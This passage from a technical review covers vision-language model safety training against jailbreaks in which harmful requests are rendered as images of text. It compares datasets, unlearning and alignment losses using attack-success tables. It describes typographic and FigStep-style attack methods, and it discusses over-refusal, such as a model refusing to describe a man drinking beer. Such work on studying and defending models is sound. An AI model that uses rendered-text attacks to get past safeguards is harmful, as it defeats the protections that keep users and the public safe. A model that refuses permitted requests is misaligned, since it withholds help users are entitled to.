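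All three kinds of prompt are typed. Web images may contain words, but the team doesn't describe turning requests into images. It also doesn't report what share of the data contains rendered text, or whether it includes harmless requests rendered the same way.

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on samples of different sizes, using both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that relies on a reward model, and tested it on MM-SafetyBench. The benchmark's text-only and typographic conditions use the same questions, so the results are more informative than VLGuard's about the gap between the two conditions, even though only the key phrase is in the image. There is no FigStep result in the main text.

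| Training samples | PPO, typed ASR | PPO, typographic ASR | DPO, typed ASR | DPO, typographic ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 22.6% | 34.5% | 22.6% |
| 1,000 | 31.0% | 19.1% | 30.4% | 17.9% |
| 5,000 | 6.0% | 13.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 30,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 90,000 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

With PPO, the attack success rate (ASR) fell faster for typed requests than for rendered ones. The rendered ASR was 12 points below the typed ASR before training and 7 points above it after 5,000 samples, and the gap disappeared only at 30,000. With DPO, the two rates converged by 5,000 samples. Training on too small a safety set may therefore make rendered requests more successful than typed ones when they weren't before, at least with some training methods.

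The percentages are all multiples of 1/168, which suggests that the team used 168 questions rather than the full 1,680. At that size, the PPO results for 10,000 samples represent one typed success and ten typographic ones, and that difference is probably real. The differences in the last two rows are only one or two questions.

The team also used 30,000 samples to compare training with and without updates to the connector. Updating the connector made almost no difference on typed tests. For images that combine a generated picture with the key phrase, it cut the ASR from 5.4% to 1.2% with DPO but raised it from 1.8% to 3.0% with PPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a trainable connector helps the model detect harm in images, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from so few questions.

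### HoliSafe

*HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) was built to cover combinations of image and text that earlier training sets left out. An unsafe image can come with safe or unsafe text, and so can a safe image. A safe image and safe text can also be harmful together, which makes five cases. HoliSafe covers all five with 10,215 training pairs on 4,893 images and 4,031 test pairs on 1,796 images. About 64% of the images come from the training sets of VLGuard, SPA-VL and LLaVAGuard, and the rest are synthetic. GPT-4o wrote the instructions and responses.

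Like SPA-VL's, HoliSafe's construction procedure has no step that renders a request as an image. Any memes or advertisements taken from VLGuard would contain text, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many there are. They classify FigStep as an unsafe image with safe text. HoliSafe includes this combination, but as pictures with typed questions.

The team trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B on HoliSafe and 10,000 helpfulness samples, with an added classifier for harmful images. They left FigStep out of their evaluation because earlier methods had already brought ASR on it close to zero. On MM-SafetyBench, the typographic ASR was 53.3% for the original LLaVA, 28.3% for the SPA-VL version, 7.9% for the VLGuard version and 7.7% for their own.

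These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who reported a fall from 22.6% to 0.6% after DPO training on SPA-VL. Both teams found a large improvement, but more than a quarter of the attacks still worked in the first team's test. The two tests probably used different question samples and judges, so a developer choosing a dataset should compare results only within a single study.

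In Lee and colleagues' study, VLGuard outperformed the much larger SPA-VL by 20 points on images with a rendered phrase. VLGuard's memes and advertisements may have helped. Its refusals may also provide a clearer training signal than SPA-VL's preferred replies, 11.7% of which an automatic judge rated unsafe. The two datasets differ in too many other ways to tell whether either of these explains the gap.

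The VLGuard model did much worse on HoliSafe's own test. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, it answered 63.7% of the safe typed questions about unsafe images, compared with 70.9% for the original LLaVA and 22.3% for the HoliSafe model. The VLGuard model refused every FigStep image but still responded to most of HoliSafe's unsafe images, so what it learned about harm in images was fairly narrow. The HoliSafe model had the advantage of training on data from the same pipeline as the test.

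HoliSafe has its own weakness as training data. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) tested whether models could tell harmful from harmless combinations of individually safe images and text. Ranking 1,400 cases by the typed request alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.914, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on such data could lower its ASR by learning which typed wordings indicate harm, but this would not help it refuse a rendered request paired with a neutral typed instruction.

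### Training sets from 2025 and 2026

Many newer datasets focus on harm that depends on what a picture depicts. *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios* (2025) lists examples such as a picture of railway tracks with typed text about wanting to play there. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) takes its images from COCO, a collection of ordinary scenes, so any harm has to come from combining the picture with the question. MIS (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025), from *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, is built around requests with several images. *SEA* (2025) uses no real images and pairs typed safety data with synthetic embeddings in place of an encoded picture.

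Datasets for guard models, which classify requests or replies rather than answer them, draw on a wider range of images. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) uses more than 200 million photographs from the internet and images generated from a pool of 1.1 million text prompts. A collection that large will include photographs of signs, screens and documents, but this incidental text is a poor substitute for harmful requests and matched harmless ones.

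*GuardTrace-VL* (2025) turns text-only queries into multimodal inputs, partly with conventional image generation and partly with techniques borrowed from jailbreak attacks. It uses the resulting data to train a detector that monitors a model's reasoning and answers, so the data does not directly teach an assistant to refuse.

### Tests that became training data

Harmful requests shown as images of text are much easier to find in benchmarks than in fine-tuning datasets. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 28,000 attacks built from 2,000 harmful queries. Of these, 20,000 are typed attacks paired with a blank, random, natural or generated image. The other 8,000 put the harmful content in the image, using FigStep's default layout and the three image types of MM-SafetyBench. If each of these four methods was applied once to each query, which would account for the 8,000, then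 2,000 attacks (7% of the benchmark) show a whole request as text, and another 4,000 (14%) show only a key phrase, either alone or with a generated picture. The paper describes no harmless counterparts to the queries.

The FigStep items in this benchmark had an attack success rate of only 8.35% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 84.0% and 90.4% in the studies by Gong and Zong. Luo and colleagues used different queries and judged the replies with the Llama Guard classifier. Zong and colleagues found that this classifier sometimes labels harmful replies as safe, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

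Later teams have used both JailBreakV and MM-SafetyBench for training:

- *SafeCoT* (2025) draws on all 1,680 MM-SafetyBench samples for its safety data and splits its data into 90% for fine-tuning and 10% for evaluation.
- *The Safety Reminder* (2025) trains a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors added to the model's input, on 227 attacks from JailBreakV and 1,000 harmless samples from another dataset.
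- *Falcon* (2025) adapts questions and images from JailBreakV, SPA-VL and a third dataset to train a judge of harmful replies.

Training on a benchmark is fine as long as nobody treats the score on it as evidence of generalisation. The 10% of MM-SafetyBench that *SafeCoT* holds back contains new questions, but they come from the same 13 scenarios and the same pipeline for extracting and displaying key phrases. A low attack success rate on them shows that the model has learned to handle that format, but not how it would respond to a different one.

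JailBreakV contains images in FigStep's default layout, so training on it may expose a model to the FigStep format even if its developers never used the original 500 questions. It is unclear how much this affected *The Safety Reminder*, which kept only attacks that LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered. That probably favoured typed attacks, since the model answered about 60% of them in Luo and colleagues' tests. *Falcon* raises the further concern that a judge trained on a benchmark's images may be more accurate on that benchmark than on unfamiliar ones, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

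Datasets can also share images. HoliSafe's real images come from the training sets of VLGuard and SPA-VL, among others, and Lee and colleagues split the combined pool into training and test sets afterwards. The VLGuard and SPA-VL models may therefore have trained on some of HoliSafe's test images. If anything, this should have helped them, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the HoliSafe model did better, but it does mean the test is not wholly new to any of the three models.

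Some recent work makes such overlaps easier to avoid. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) labels each of its evaluation sets as a held-out split, a held-out dataset or a held-out domain. *Compositional Unalignment* trains only on COCO and tests on a benchmark with its own images. Even a test set that doesn't overlap with the training data can leave out rendered text. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) trains on HoliSafe and tests on MM-SafetyBench, but uses only the images generated by Stable Diffusion, not the typographic ones.

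Harmless rendered requests are the rarest type of data in these datasets. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of needless refusals and robustness, uses the same typed prompt with every image, whether the instructions in the image are harmful or benign. Park and colleagues made their harmless FigStep counterparts in a similar way, replacing the words in the image with an innocent task such as making pizza dough. Both sets were made for evaluation or analysis.

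| Dataset | Team or paper | Original purpose | Harmful text in images | Harmless rendered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | Zong and colleagues | Training and test | Memes and advertisements | None described |
| SPA-VL | Zhang and colleagues | Training and test | None described | None described |
| HoliSafe | Lee and colleagues | Training and test | None described | None described |
| MM-SafetyBench | Liu and colleagues | Test | Key phrases, alone or with a picture | None described |
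| JailBreakV-28K | Luo and colleagues | Test | Whole requests and key phrases | None described |
| DUAL-Bench | *DUAL-Bench* | Test | Whole requests | Yes |

### A balanced training set

A training set aimed at the refusal gap would need harmful and harmless requests, each in typed and rendered form, grouped into sets of four examples. For instance, a harmful request for a phishing email might be paired with a harmless request, similar in wording and length, for a notice that teaches staff to recognise phishing.

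| | Typed | Rendered |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Harmless twin** | Answer | Answer |

A set of 1,000 families has 4,000 examples, half of them refusals, and is not much larger than VLGuard. A program can render the text with little effort, so most of the work is in writing good twins.

The harmless rendered cell is the one that developers are most likely to leave out, and the omission is costly. Suppose a model judges typed requests correctly but refuses every image of text. The table shows how often this and three other rules give the desired response, with and without that cell:

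| Rule the model might learn | Three cells, no harmless rendered requests | All four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 67% | 50% |
| Judge typed requests, refuse all rendered ones | 100% | 75% |
| Judge typed requests, answer all rendered ones | 67% | 75% |
| Judge the request in either form | 100% | 100% |

With three cells, training can't distinguish the second rule from the fourth. With four, only the fourth gets everything right.

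Even when the cells are balanced, other differences between examples can reveal the correct response. The typed instruction that accompanies a rendered request should be identical for the harmful request and its twin, and so should the font, layout and image size. The typed examples should also vary in their images. *The Uncontrolled Variable* showed that attaching a blank image can change how often a model refuses, so a developer might give a third of the typed families no image, a third a blank one and a third an image of unrelated harmless text. The model then can't infer where the request is from the presence of an image or of text in it.

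Li and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this idea for evaluation. They crossed three kinds of typed query with eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, random noise and three styles of rendered text. The FigStep ablation found very different results for questions and completion tasks, so for training, a developer could randomly assign half of the families to be phrased as questions and half as completion tasks, with the same form for all four members of a family.

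A simple check before training can catch leaked refusal labels. A classifier given only the typed instructions from the rendered examples should do no better than chance at predicting which examples call for a refusal. HoliSafe's typed requests would have failed this kind of check. A second classifier, given only the word count and image dimensions, should also do no better than chance.

The harmless examples need good target answers. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* uses self-distilled benign data, meaning answers that the model itself produced, and reports that this limited over-refusal. Training on these answers doesn't pull the model towards another writer's style, but the developer would have to check that the original model reads the rendered text correctly. The developer would also mix in general helpfulness data. In Lee and colleagues' ablation, adding 15,000 samples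 of such data reduced refusals of harmless requests from 1.0% to 0.1% but raised the ASR from 10.4% to 19.2%.

When dividing the data into training and test sets, the developer must keep each family together. Otherwise, a request that the model saw as typed text in training could appear as an image in the test. The test set should also include renderings that the training set lacks, and it should leave out FigStep and MM-SafetyBench so that both can still serve as outside checks.

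The test set may need to be as large as the training set. Suppose it has 300 harmful requests, and that the trained model answers 6 of them only when typed and 15 only when rendered. The refusal gap is $(15-6)/300$, or 3 points. With $b$ and $c$ for the two counts and $n$ for the number of requests, its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(c-b)^2/n}}{n},$$

or about 1.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 6 points. With 1,000 requests and the same proportions, it narrows to between 1.4 and 4.6 points. The harmless twins provide matching estimates of needless refusals for typed and rendered requests.

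Four cells leave out requests split between the typed text and the image, as in MM-SafetyBench's typographic condition. Covering those would take two more cells, one for harmful requests and one for harmless requests, with the same phrase moved from the typed text into the image in both.

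## Whether text-only safety training protects the image channel

Typed safety data is plentiful and takes little compute to train on. If training on it also made a model refuse harmful requests shown as images of text, developers would not need to collect images. Two 2024 studies tested text-only training on LLaVA-1.5-7B and reached opposite conclusions.

### Refusals learned from typed examples

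Zong and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a text-only safety set that other researchers built for LLaMA language models. They mixed in the same 5,000 helpfulness samples they used with VLGuard, so the two runs differed only in their safety data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on each test, again judged by searching for stock refusal phrases.

| Safety data | AdvBench | AdvBench, told to begin by agreeing | Harmful typed instruction, safe picture | Harmful picture | FigStep |
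|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45% | 78.27% | 87.46% | 72.62% | 90.40% |
| Text only | 0.00% | 8.90% | 85.13% | 56.57% | 87.00% |
| VLGuard | 0.00% | 13.08% | 0.90% | 0.23% | 0.00% |

Text-only training worked at least as well as VLGuard on requests with no image. It had almost no effect on FigStep, where 435 of the 500 replies contained no refusal phrase, compared with 452 before training.

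Text-only training lowered the ASR for harmful instructions with safe pictures by only about 2 points, which is surprising because the harm is in the typed text, where this training should help. Attaching a picture may have kept the model from applying what it had learned. Or VLGuard's instructions, which refer to the picture and include fairly mild policy violations, may have been too unlike the requests in the text-only set. Testing the model on the same instructions without their pictures would help separate these explanations.

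### Unlearning harmful answers

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, argued that text alone can be enough. A version published later that year has the more tentative title *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* Their reasoning was that every input eventually passes through the language model, so a language model that has stopped writing harmful text should be safe whatever form the request takes. They used unlearning, which is further training that makes chosen outputs less likely. The loss has three terms:

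$$L = -0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refuse}} + \ell_{\text{keep}}.$$

The first, $\ell_{\text{harm}}$, is the usual fine-tuning loss on a harmful answer. Because of the minus sign in front of it, training raises this loss and makes each token of the harmful answer less probable. The second term, $\ell_{\text{refuse}}$, is the same loss on a refusal, with the ordinary sign, so the model learns what to write instead. The third compares the trained model with a copy from before training on harmless prompts:

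$$\ell_{\text{keep}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{normal}}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{normal}})\big).$$

This divergence is zero when the two models predict the same next tokens and grows as they drift apart.

In the text-only version, none of the three terms involves an image. The harmful requests and answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a text safety dataset, and the harmless prompts came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The team froze the vision encoder and connector and trained low-rank corrections to the language model's attention layers for 1,000 steps of two examples each.

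They compared this with three runs on image-text data: unlearning on FigStep, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on FigStep, and SFT on samples from JailBreakV. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces, phrase match | Jailbreak in Pieces, Llama Guard | JailBreakV subset, phrase match | JailBreakV subset, Llama Guard | FigStep, human judges | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
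| None | 90.97% | 75.69% | 66.43% | 37.5% | 53.84% | |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.97% | 7.52% | 5.07% | 1.79% | 5.7% | 2.21 hours |
| Unlearning, FigStep | 43.75% | 28.47% | 33.38% | 21.03% | 4.61% | 14.71 hours |
| SFT, FigStep | 89.58% | 61.11% | 58.57% | 38.22% | 30.76% | 13.68 hours |
| SFT, JailBreakV | 8.33% | 7.86% | 0.0% | 6.79% | 16.53% | 14.26 hours |

On LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has a different language model, text-only unlearning brought the ASR on the first two tests down to between 1.4% and 4.9%.

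The comparison between text and images is imperfect because the datasets also differ in breadth. FigStep has only 500 requests in a single format, while PKU-SafeRLHF covers a broad range of typed requests. When Chakraborty and colleagues fine-tuned the model on JailBreakV instead, which mixes several kinds of attack, it did about as well on the first two tests as it had with text-only unlearning. They conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether the data includes images.

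Training on image-text data took more than six times as long as training on text alone on the same L4 graphics processor. Some increase is unavoidable, since every image lengthens the input. But training takes little time either way, and text-only training mainly saves the work of assembling the images.

### How much of this concerns rendered requests

Most of these results do not test requests rendered as images. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs pictures of harmful objects, such as weapons or drugs, with typed instructions about them. JailBreakV includes images in FigStep's format, but most of its attacks are typed, and the paper doesn't report separate results for the FigStep-format images.

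The evidence on fully rendered requests comes from a small human evaluation. Three volunteers judged 252 replies without knowing which model had produced them, and agreed closely. If the replies were spread evenly over five models and three tests, each FigStep figure rests on about 17 replies. The fall from 53.84% to 5.7% would then be from about nine harmful replies to one. That is too large a fall to explain by chance, but one harmful reply in 17 would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 20%.

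In one published reply to a FigStep image, the unlearned model first restated the image's heading, which concerned forged identity documents, then called the activity illegal and declined. So it had read the words, and it refused after it had started to reply. This fits the first term of the loss, which makes harmful text less probable at every point in an answer, not only at the start.

The same term can also ruin a model. A token's loss, $-\log p$, has no upper limit as its probability $p$ approaches zero, so training can keep lowering the probability of harmful tokens long after the model has stopped producing them. The $\ell_{\text{keep}}$ term limits this, but the text-only version applies it only to typed prompts. Chakraborty and colleagues saw no damage to visual question answering, where accuracy went from 68.17% to 68.54%, but a reward model's score for LLaVA-1.5's TruthfulQA answers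 fell from 0.49 to 0.31.

*VLSBench* reports a much worse result from applying textual unlearning to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model scored zero on MM-Vet and on both parts of MME, two tests of general visual ability, and often repeated itself. Its safe rate on the FigStep questions was 99.8%, but that is little evidence of safety in a model this damaged. A gentler variant of unlearning kept most of the general scores close to the original, so the damage isn't inevitable. Still, when ASR is low after unlearning, it is important to check that the model can still answer ordinary questions about images.

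### Harm that leaks into the typed text

*VLSBench* also offers an explanation for the success of text-only training: in many multimodal safety tests, the typed text already reveals the harm, so a model can pass without using the image. It defines a pair of image $I$ and text $T$ as leaking if a safety judge $J$ finds both the pair and the text alone unsafe, that is, $J(T,I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$.

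A vision version of Llama Guard 3 classified 65.36% of JailBreakV's plain queries as unsafe with their images, and 65.00% as unsafe both with and without them. The difference, which is the share classified as unsafe only with the image, was under 1 point on all four datasets the researchers examined. They then built a benchmark of 2,241 image-text pairs in which the typed question is harmless and the harm depends on the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely to 6.6% of these pairs. Text-only training raised this to about 14%, supervised fine-tuning on image-text pairs to 21.3%, and preference training on image-text pairs to 27.0%.

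This is a fair criticism of Chakraborty and colleagues' main results, since one of their two image tests was a subset of JailBreakV. It should not apply to FigStep, whose typed instruction doesn't reveal the topic of the request. But FigStep is one of the four datasets, and 54.80% of its pairs are unsafe, with 54.40% unsafe from the text as well.

The likely reason is that the team typed the harmful question alongside the image. In their published FigStep example, the typed question is about evading the police and repeats what the image shows. The percentages also support this explanation. FigStep's normal instruction is the same for every question, so a consistent judge would give it the same verdict every time, and the second figure would be either 0% or equal to the first. The leakage the team measured therefore seems to come from their version of the test. For the same reason, their 96.4%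 safe rate for text-only SFT on the FigStep questions doesn't contradict Zong and colleagues' 87.0% ASR.

### Text-only training on newer models

Ding and colleagues made the missing comparison by following the *VLSBench* team's setup for text-only SFT, with SafeRLHF as the data, and then testing the models on FigStep with its harmless typed instruction. Both teams used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies. The table shows *VLSBench*'s safe rates converted to ASRs.

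| Model | Question apparently typed and rendered: before | After | Question only rendered: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.4% | 2.2% | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.8% | 1.2% | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | | | 38.8% | 30.6% |

The 58.5% for Qwen2-VL may be a misprint. To two decimals it is 58.53%, which is also the model's score on an unrelated benchmark and is not a possible percentage of 500 questions with one reply each. The figure after training doesn't have this problem. It suggests that Qwen2-VL learned to refuse nearly all of the questions when they were also given as text, but still answered almost a fifth when they were only in the image.

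The InternVL result is the strongest evidence against relying on text-only training. The same data and method that nearly eliminated successful attacks on LLaVA-13B removed only about a fifth of them on InternVL. Post-hoc training on VLGuard reduced the attack success rate to 0.0% for all three models. LLaVA benefited most from typed examples, although the evidence that recent models refuse typed and rendered text through shared mechanisms suggests that the newer models should have benefited more.

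InternVL may have answered some of the remaining requests because its safety training didn't cover them, rather than because they were shown as images. Advice questions make up 30% of FigStep's test, close to the 30.6% of requests that InternVL still answered, and a general text safety set, unlike VLGuard, may not teach a model to refuse them. Results by topic would show whether InternVL was still answering requests for malware or mostly requests for advice.

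### What could reconcile the results

Differences between judges explain some of the disagreement. Before safety training, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of 90.4% in Zong and colleagues' test and 53.84% in Chakraborty and colleagues', so many of its original replies to FigStep probably contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything that people considered harmful. Chakraborty and colleagues give examples of errors by both automatic judges: phrase matching missed a refusal that called the task unlawful, and Llama Guard flagged a reply that only transcribed the heading and left the list empty. Some of the 435 apparent attack successes after text-only training could be similar harmless replies. But nearly all of them would have to be harmless to bring the 87% ASR down to the other study's level, and the model did use stock refusals on AdvBench, where its ASR was zero.

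Suppressing harmful answers may transfer better than teaching refusals. On the same FigStep data, the attack success rate was 4.61% after unlearning and 30.76% after SFT. Chakraborty and colleagues think SFT makes the model memorise a fixed reply to particular prompts, while unlearning steers it away from harmful text in general. But their SFT baseline looks weak, since it failed on nearly a third of the images from the set it was trained on, and VLGuard reached 0.0% without training on any of them. Ding and colleagues' LLaVA-13B result also shows that a model can learn to refuse FigStep from typed refusals, without a suppression term.

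The choice of which weights to train is a less promising explanation. Typed safety examples never pass through the vision encoder or connector, so they can only change the language model, whether a developer uses full or low-rank fine-tuning. Chakraborty and colleagues used low-rank training. Zong and colleagues describe their comparison as low-rank too, but the figures in its VLGuard row match their full fine-tuning results, so it is unclear how they trained the text-only model. Training on VLGuard worked equally well on FigStep with either method.

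The training mix seems a better explanation. Both studies in which text-only training worked on LLaVA used SafeRLHF, while the one in which it failed used a different safety dataset. The harmless examples also differed. Zong and colleagues took theirs from LLaVA's visual training data, where images come with helpful answers, while every refusal in the text-only run came without an image. A model could have fit that mix by learning to comply whenever an image is present, which would explain why it kept following harmful typed instructions paired with a safe picture. In the unlearning study, the harmless prompts were also typed, so the model couldn't use the presence of an image to tell when to comply.

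None of these studies tested that explanation, but a small experiment could. It would take four training runs starting from the same model, pairing each of the two text-only safety sets with helpfulness data that includes images in one run and has none in the other. If the helpfulness data is responsible, the two runs without images should have a much lower ASR on FigStep, whichever safety set they use.

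## Training objectives that tie images of text to the refusal of typed text

Refusal examples teach a model what to write when it sees a harmful image. They don't require the model to treat an image of text like the same words typed, so it can fit the examples by refusing any image that looks a certain way. Other methods train the model to handle images of text as it already handles typed text. If these methods work, the model responds to a request in an image as it would if the request were typed, and so still answers harmless ones.

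### A schematic paired loss

Nobody appears to have published a method that trains refusal on the same requests in both typed and image form. The loss below is therefore an untested sketch. Let $x$ be a harmful typed request, $r(x)$ the same request rendered as an image and shown with a neutral typed instruction, $y$ a refusal, and $z$ a harmless request that closely resembles $x$. The model being trained is $p_\theta$, and $p_0$ is a frozen copy from before training.

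$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid r(x)) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid r(x))\big) + \mu\, K(z)$$

$$K(z) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid z) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid z)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid z) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid r(z))\big)$$

The refusal term, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid r(x))$, is ordinary safety fine-tuning on a rendered request. The consistency term, weighted by $\lambda$, grows as the model's predictions for the rendered request diverge from the frozen copy's predictions for the typed request. The preservation term, weighted by $\mu$, does the same for the harmless twin, both typed and rendered.

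For example, suppose a reply can only be a refusal or an answer. The frozen copy refuses the typed harmful request with probability 95% and the typed harmless twin with probability 2%. Both weights are 1, and training doesn't change how the model handles typed text. The table compares the model before training with two models that training might produce.

| | Before training | Selective model | Refuses all images of text |
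|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses rendered harmful request | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| Refuses rendered harmless twin | 10% | 3% | 95% |
| Refusal term | 1.61 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Consistency term | 1.34 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Preservation term | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.84 |
| Total loss | 3.00 | 0.12 | 2.89 |

The model that refuses every image of text would have the lower loss, 0.05 compared with 0.12, if the preservation term were left out. It scores only slightly better than the untrained model when the term is included.

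The refusal and consistency terms can also conflict. If the frozen copy refuses a typed request with probability $p$, the two terms together are smallest when the model refuses the rendered version with probability

$$q = \frac{1+\lambda p}{1+\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda = 1$ and the model refuses a typed request for legal advice 30% of the time, $q$ is 65%, so training would make the model much stricter about the image than about the text. Dropping the refusal term gives $q = p$, which closes the gap but repeats every failure on typed text when the same request is shown as an image. A developer would do better to fix the refusals of typed requests first and then train the model to match them on images.

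The target comes from a frozen copy of the model because the loss could otherwise fall as the model in training became more likely to answer the typed request.

Pairing typed requests with image versions is mostly mechanical. *Text2VLM* (2025) converts text-only datasets into versions with text in images to evaluate models, and found that refusal rates dropped considerably on the converted versions. The same kind of conversion could produce training data, provided that the request stays the same in both forms. *MMAligner* (2026) found that four open models' average refusal rate on questions from MM-SafetyBench fell by 31.61% when equivalent unsafe requests moved from text alone to text with an image. Two model judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, rated 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs as having the same intent, so a loss of meaning can't explain much of the fall.

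The typed request in each pair also needs an image, or the loss would train on the effect of attaching one. *The Uncontrolled Variable* has a suitable control, a picture of a typed caption about a mountain landscape, which contains readable text unrelated to the request.

### Self-distillation for reading accuracy

The published work closest to the consistency term concerns accuracy rather than refusal. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on typed questions and on images of the same questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% when the questions were typed and 30.7% when they were shown as images. The team classified more than 4,000 errors and concluded that poor reading was not the main cause. When given images, the models wrote replies 5 to 19 times shorter and skipped the working.

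Sun and colleagues then collected the reasoning that two open models wrote for typed questions, replaced each question with an image of its text, and fine-tuned each model to produce the same reasoning it had written before. Accuracy on the image versions rose to at least the level of accuracy on typed questions, and it also improved on benchmarks outside the training data.

This is close to the consistency term in sampled form. If $y$ is now a whole reply that the frozen copy writes for the typed request, the average fine-tuning loss is

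$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid r(x))\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid r(x))\big) + H\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where the entropy $H$ doesn't depend on the weights in training. Adapting the method to refusal would mostly be a matter of adding harmful requests, for which the model's typed reply is usually a refusal. It is harder to guess what the original version does to safety. Training on harmless questions alone might make a model treat rendered text like typed text in every respect, refusals included, or it might only make the model better at carrying out whatever the image asks. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy, not refusal.

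### Text-Guided Alignment

A developer can also use Text-Guided Alignment (TGA), which trains a model to bring the hidden states of an image closer to those of a typed description of it. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced TGA in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*.

They began by looking for the layers where refusal starts. A language model multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix to get a probability for each word. Xu and colleagues applied that matrix to every layer, which gives a provisional distribution $P_j$ at layer $j$, and measured how much each word $w$ gained from one layer to the next:

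$$D_j(w) = \log \frac{P_j(w)}{P_{j-1}(w)}.$$

They assumed that the safety mechanism switches on at the first layer where an apology word such as "sorry" gained more than any other word. Attention to the toxic words in the input peaked at about the same layers, and masking those words at those layers reduced refusals more than masking them at other layers. However, the prompt told the model to apologise if the input was toxic, so the method may partly locate the layers involved in following this instruction rather than the safety mechanism.

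To compare typed text with images, the team collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a model caption each one. Three vision-language models refused the typed captions at rates within 3 percentage points of their underlying language models' in every category. Visual training had only slightly reduced their refusal of typed text, in contrast to the forgetting that Zong and colleagues measured. But none of them refused more than 6% of the pictures in any category.

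The hidden states of pictures and captions were also fairly dissimilar at the layers where refusal starts. When the team added the caption's average hidden state to every image token, the models refused more pictures, especially when the state was added at those layers. This supports the team's explanation, but the added state also gives the model a description of the harm in the form it already refuses.

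TGA builds the correction into visual training. Each training image comes with a caption from LLaVA-1.5-13B and a loosely related text, which a retrieval model picks from a large collection. The retrieved text sits in the input ahead of the image. Let $I_j$, $C_j$ and $R_j$ be the average hidden states of the image, the caption and the retrieved text at layer $j$. The added loss is

$$\sum_j \Big[ -\cos(I_j, C_j) + \log\big(1 + e^{-(\cos(I_j, C_j) - \cos(R_j, C_j))}\big) \Big].$$

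The cosine in front lowers the loss as the image becomes more similar to its caption. The logarithm adds a penalty that shrinks as the image's similarity to the caption rises relative to the retrieved text's, which discourages the model from copying the retrieved text. If the retrieved text has a cosine of 0.5 with the caption, raising the image's cosine from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers one layer's loss from 0.50 to −0.10. Training also keeps the usual loss on the model's answers.

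The team trained on LLaVA's own images, 558,000 in the first stage and 665,000 in the second, and added no safety examples. The retrieval collection does include a little safety data, since 5,000 of its 1.158 million texts are toxic passages that the team generated. The team trained the connector alone and then the whole model, on 64 V100 processors. This is much more work than post-hoc fine-tuning because it repeats visual training from the start.

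The results below are defence success rates, the share of inputs for which the model avoided a toxic reply according to a Llama 2 judge. All three models use Mistral-7B as their language model.

| Content | Typed caption, language model alone | Picture, LLaVA-1.6 | Picture, TGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 52.5% | 2.0% | 30.8% |
| Knives | 45.9% | 1.2% | 29.4% |
| Insulting gestures | 43.2% | 0.8% | 22.7% |
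| Alcohol | 32.5% | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| Pornography | 27.5% | 1.1% | 20.7% |
| Cigarettes | 22.6% | 0.2% | 17.3% |
| Blood | 12.3% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

With TGA, the defence rate on images reached between 53% and 77% of the language model's rate on typed captions. The training did not reduce general ability, as measured by ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures. TGA scored 71.7%, compared with 67.9% for a LLaVA-1.5 that the team retrained on Mistral. In runs on 100,000 images, corrupting a fifth of the captions lowered the defence rate only from 18.6% to 17.0%.

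However, the test asks the model to describe a picture and counts a refusal as a success. In one published example, TGA declines to describe a man drinking a glass of beer. Many people would call that refusal needless, and it bears little resemblance to refusing a user who wants instructions for something dangerous.

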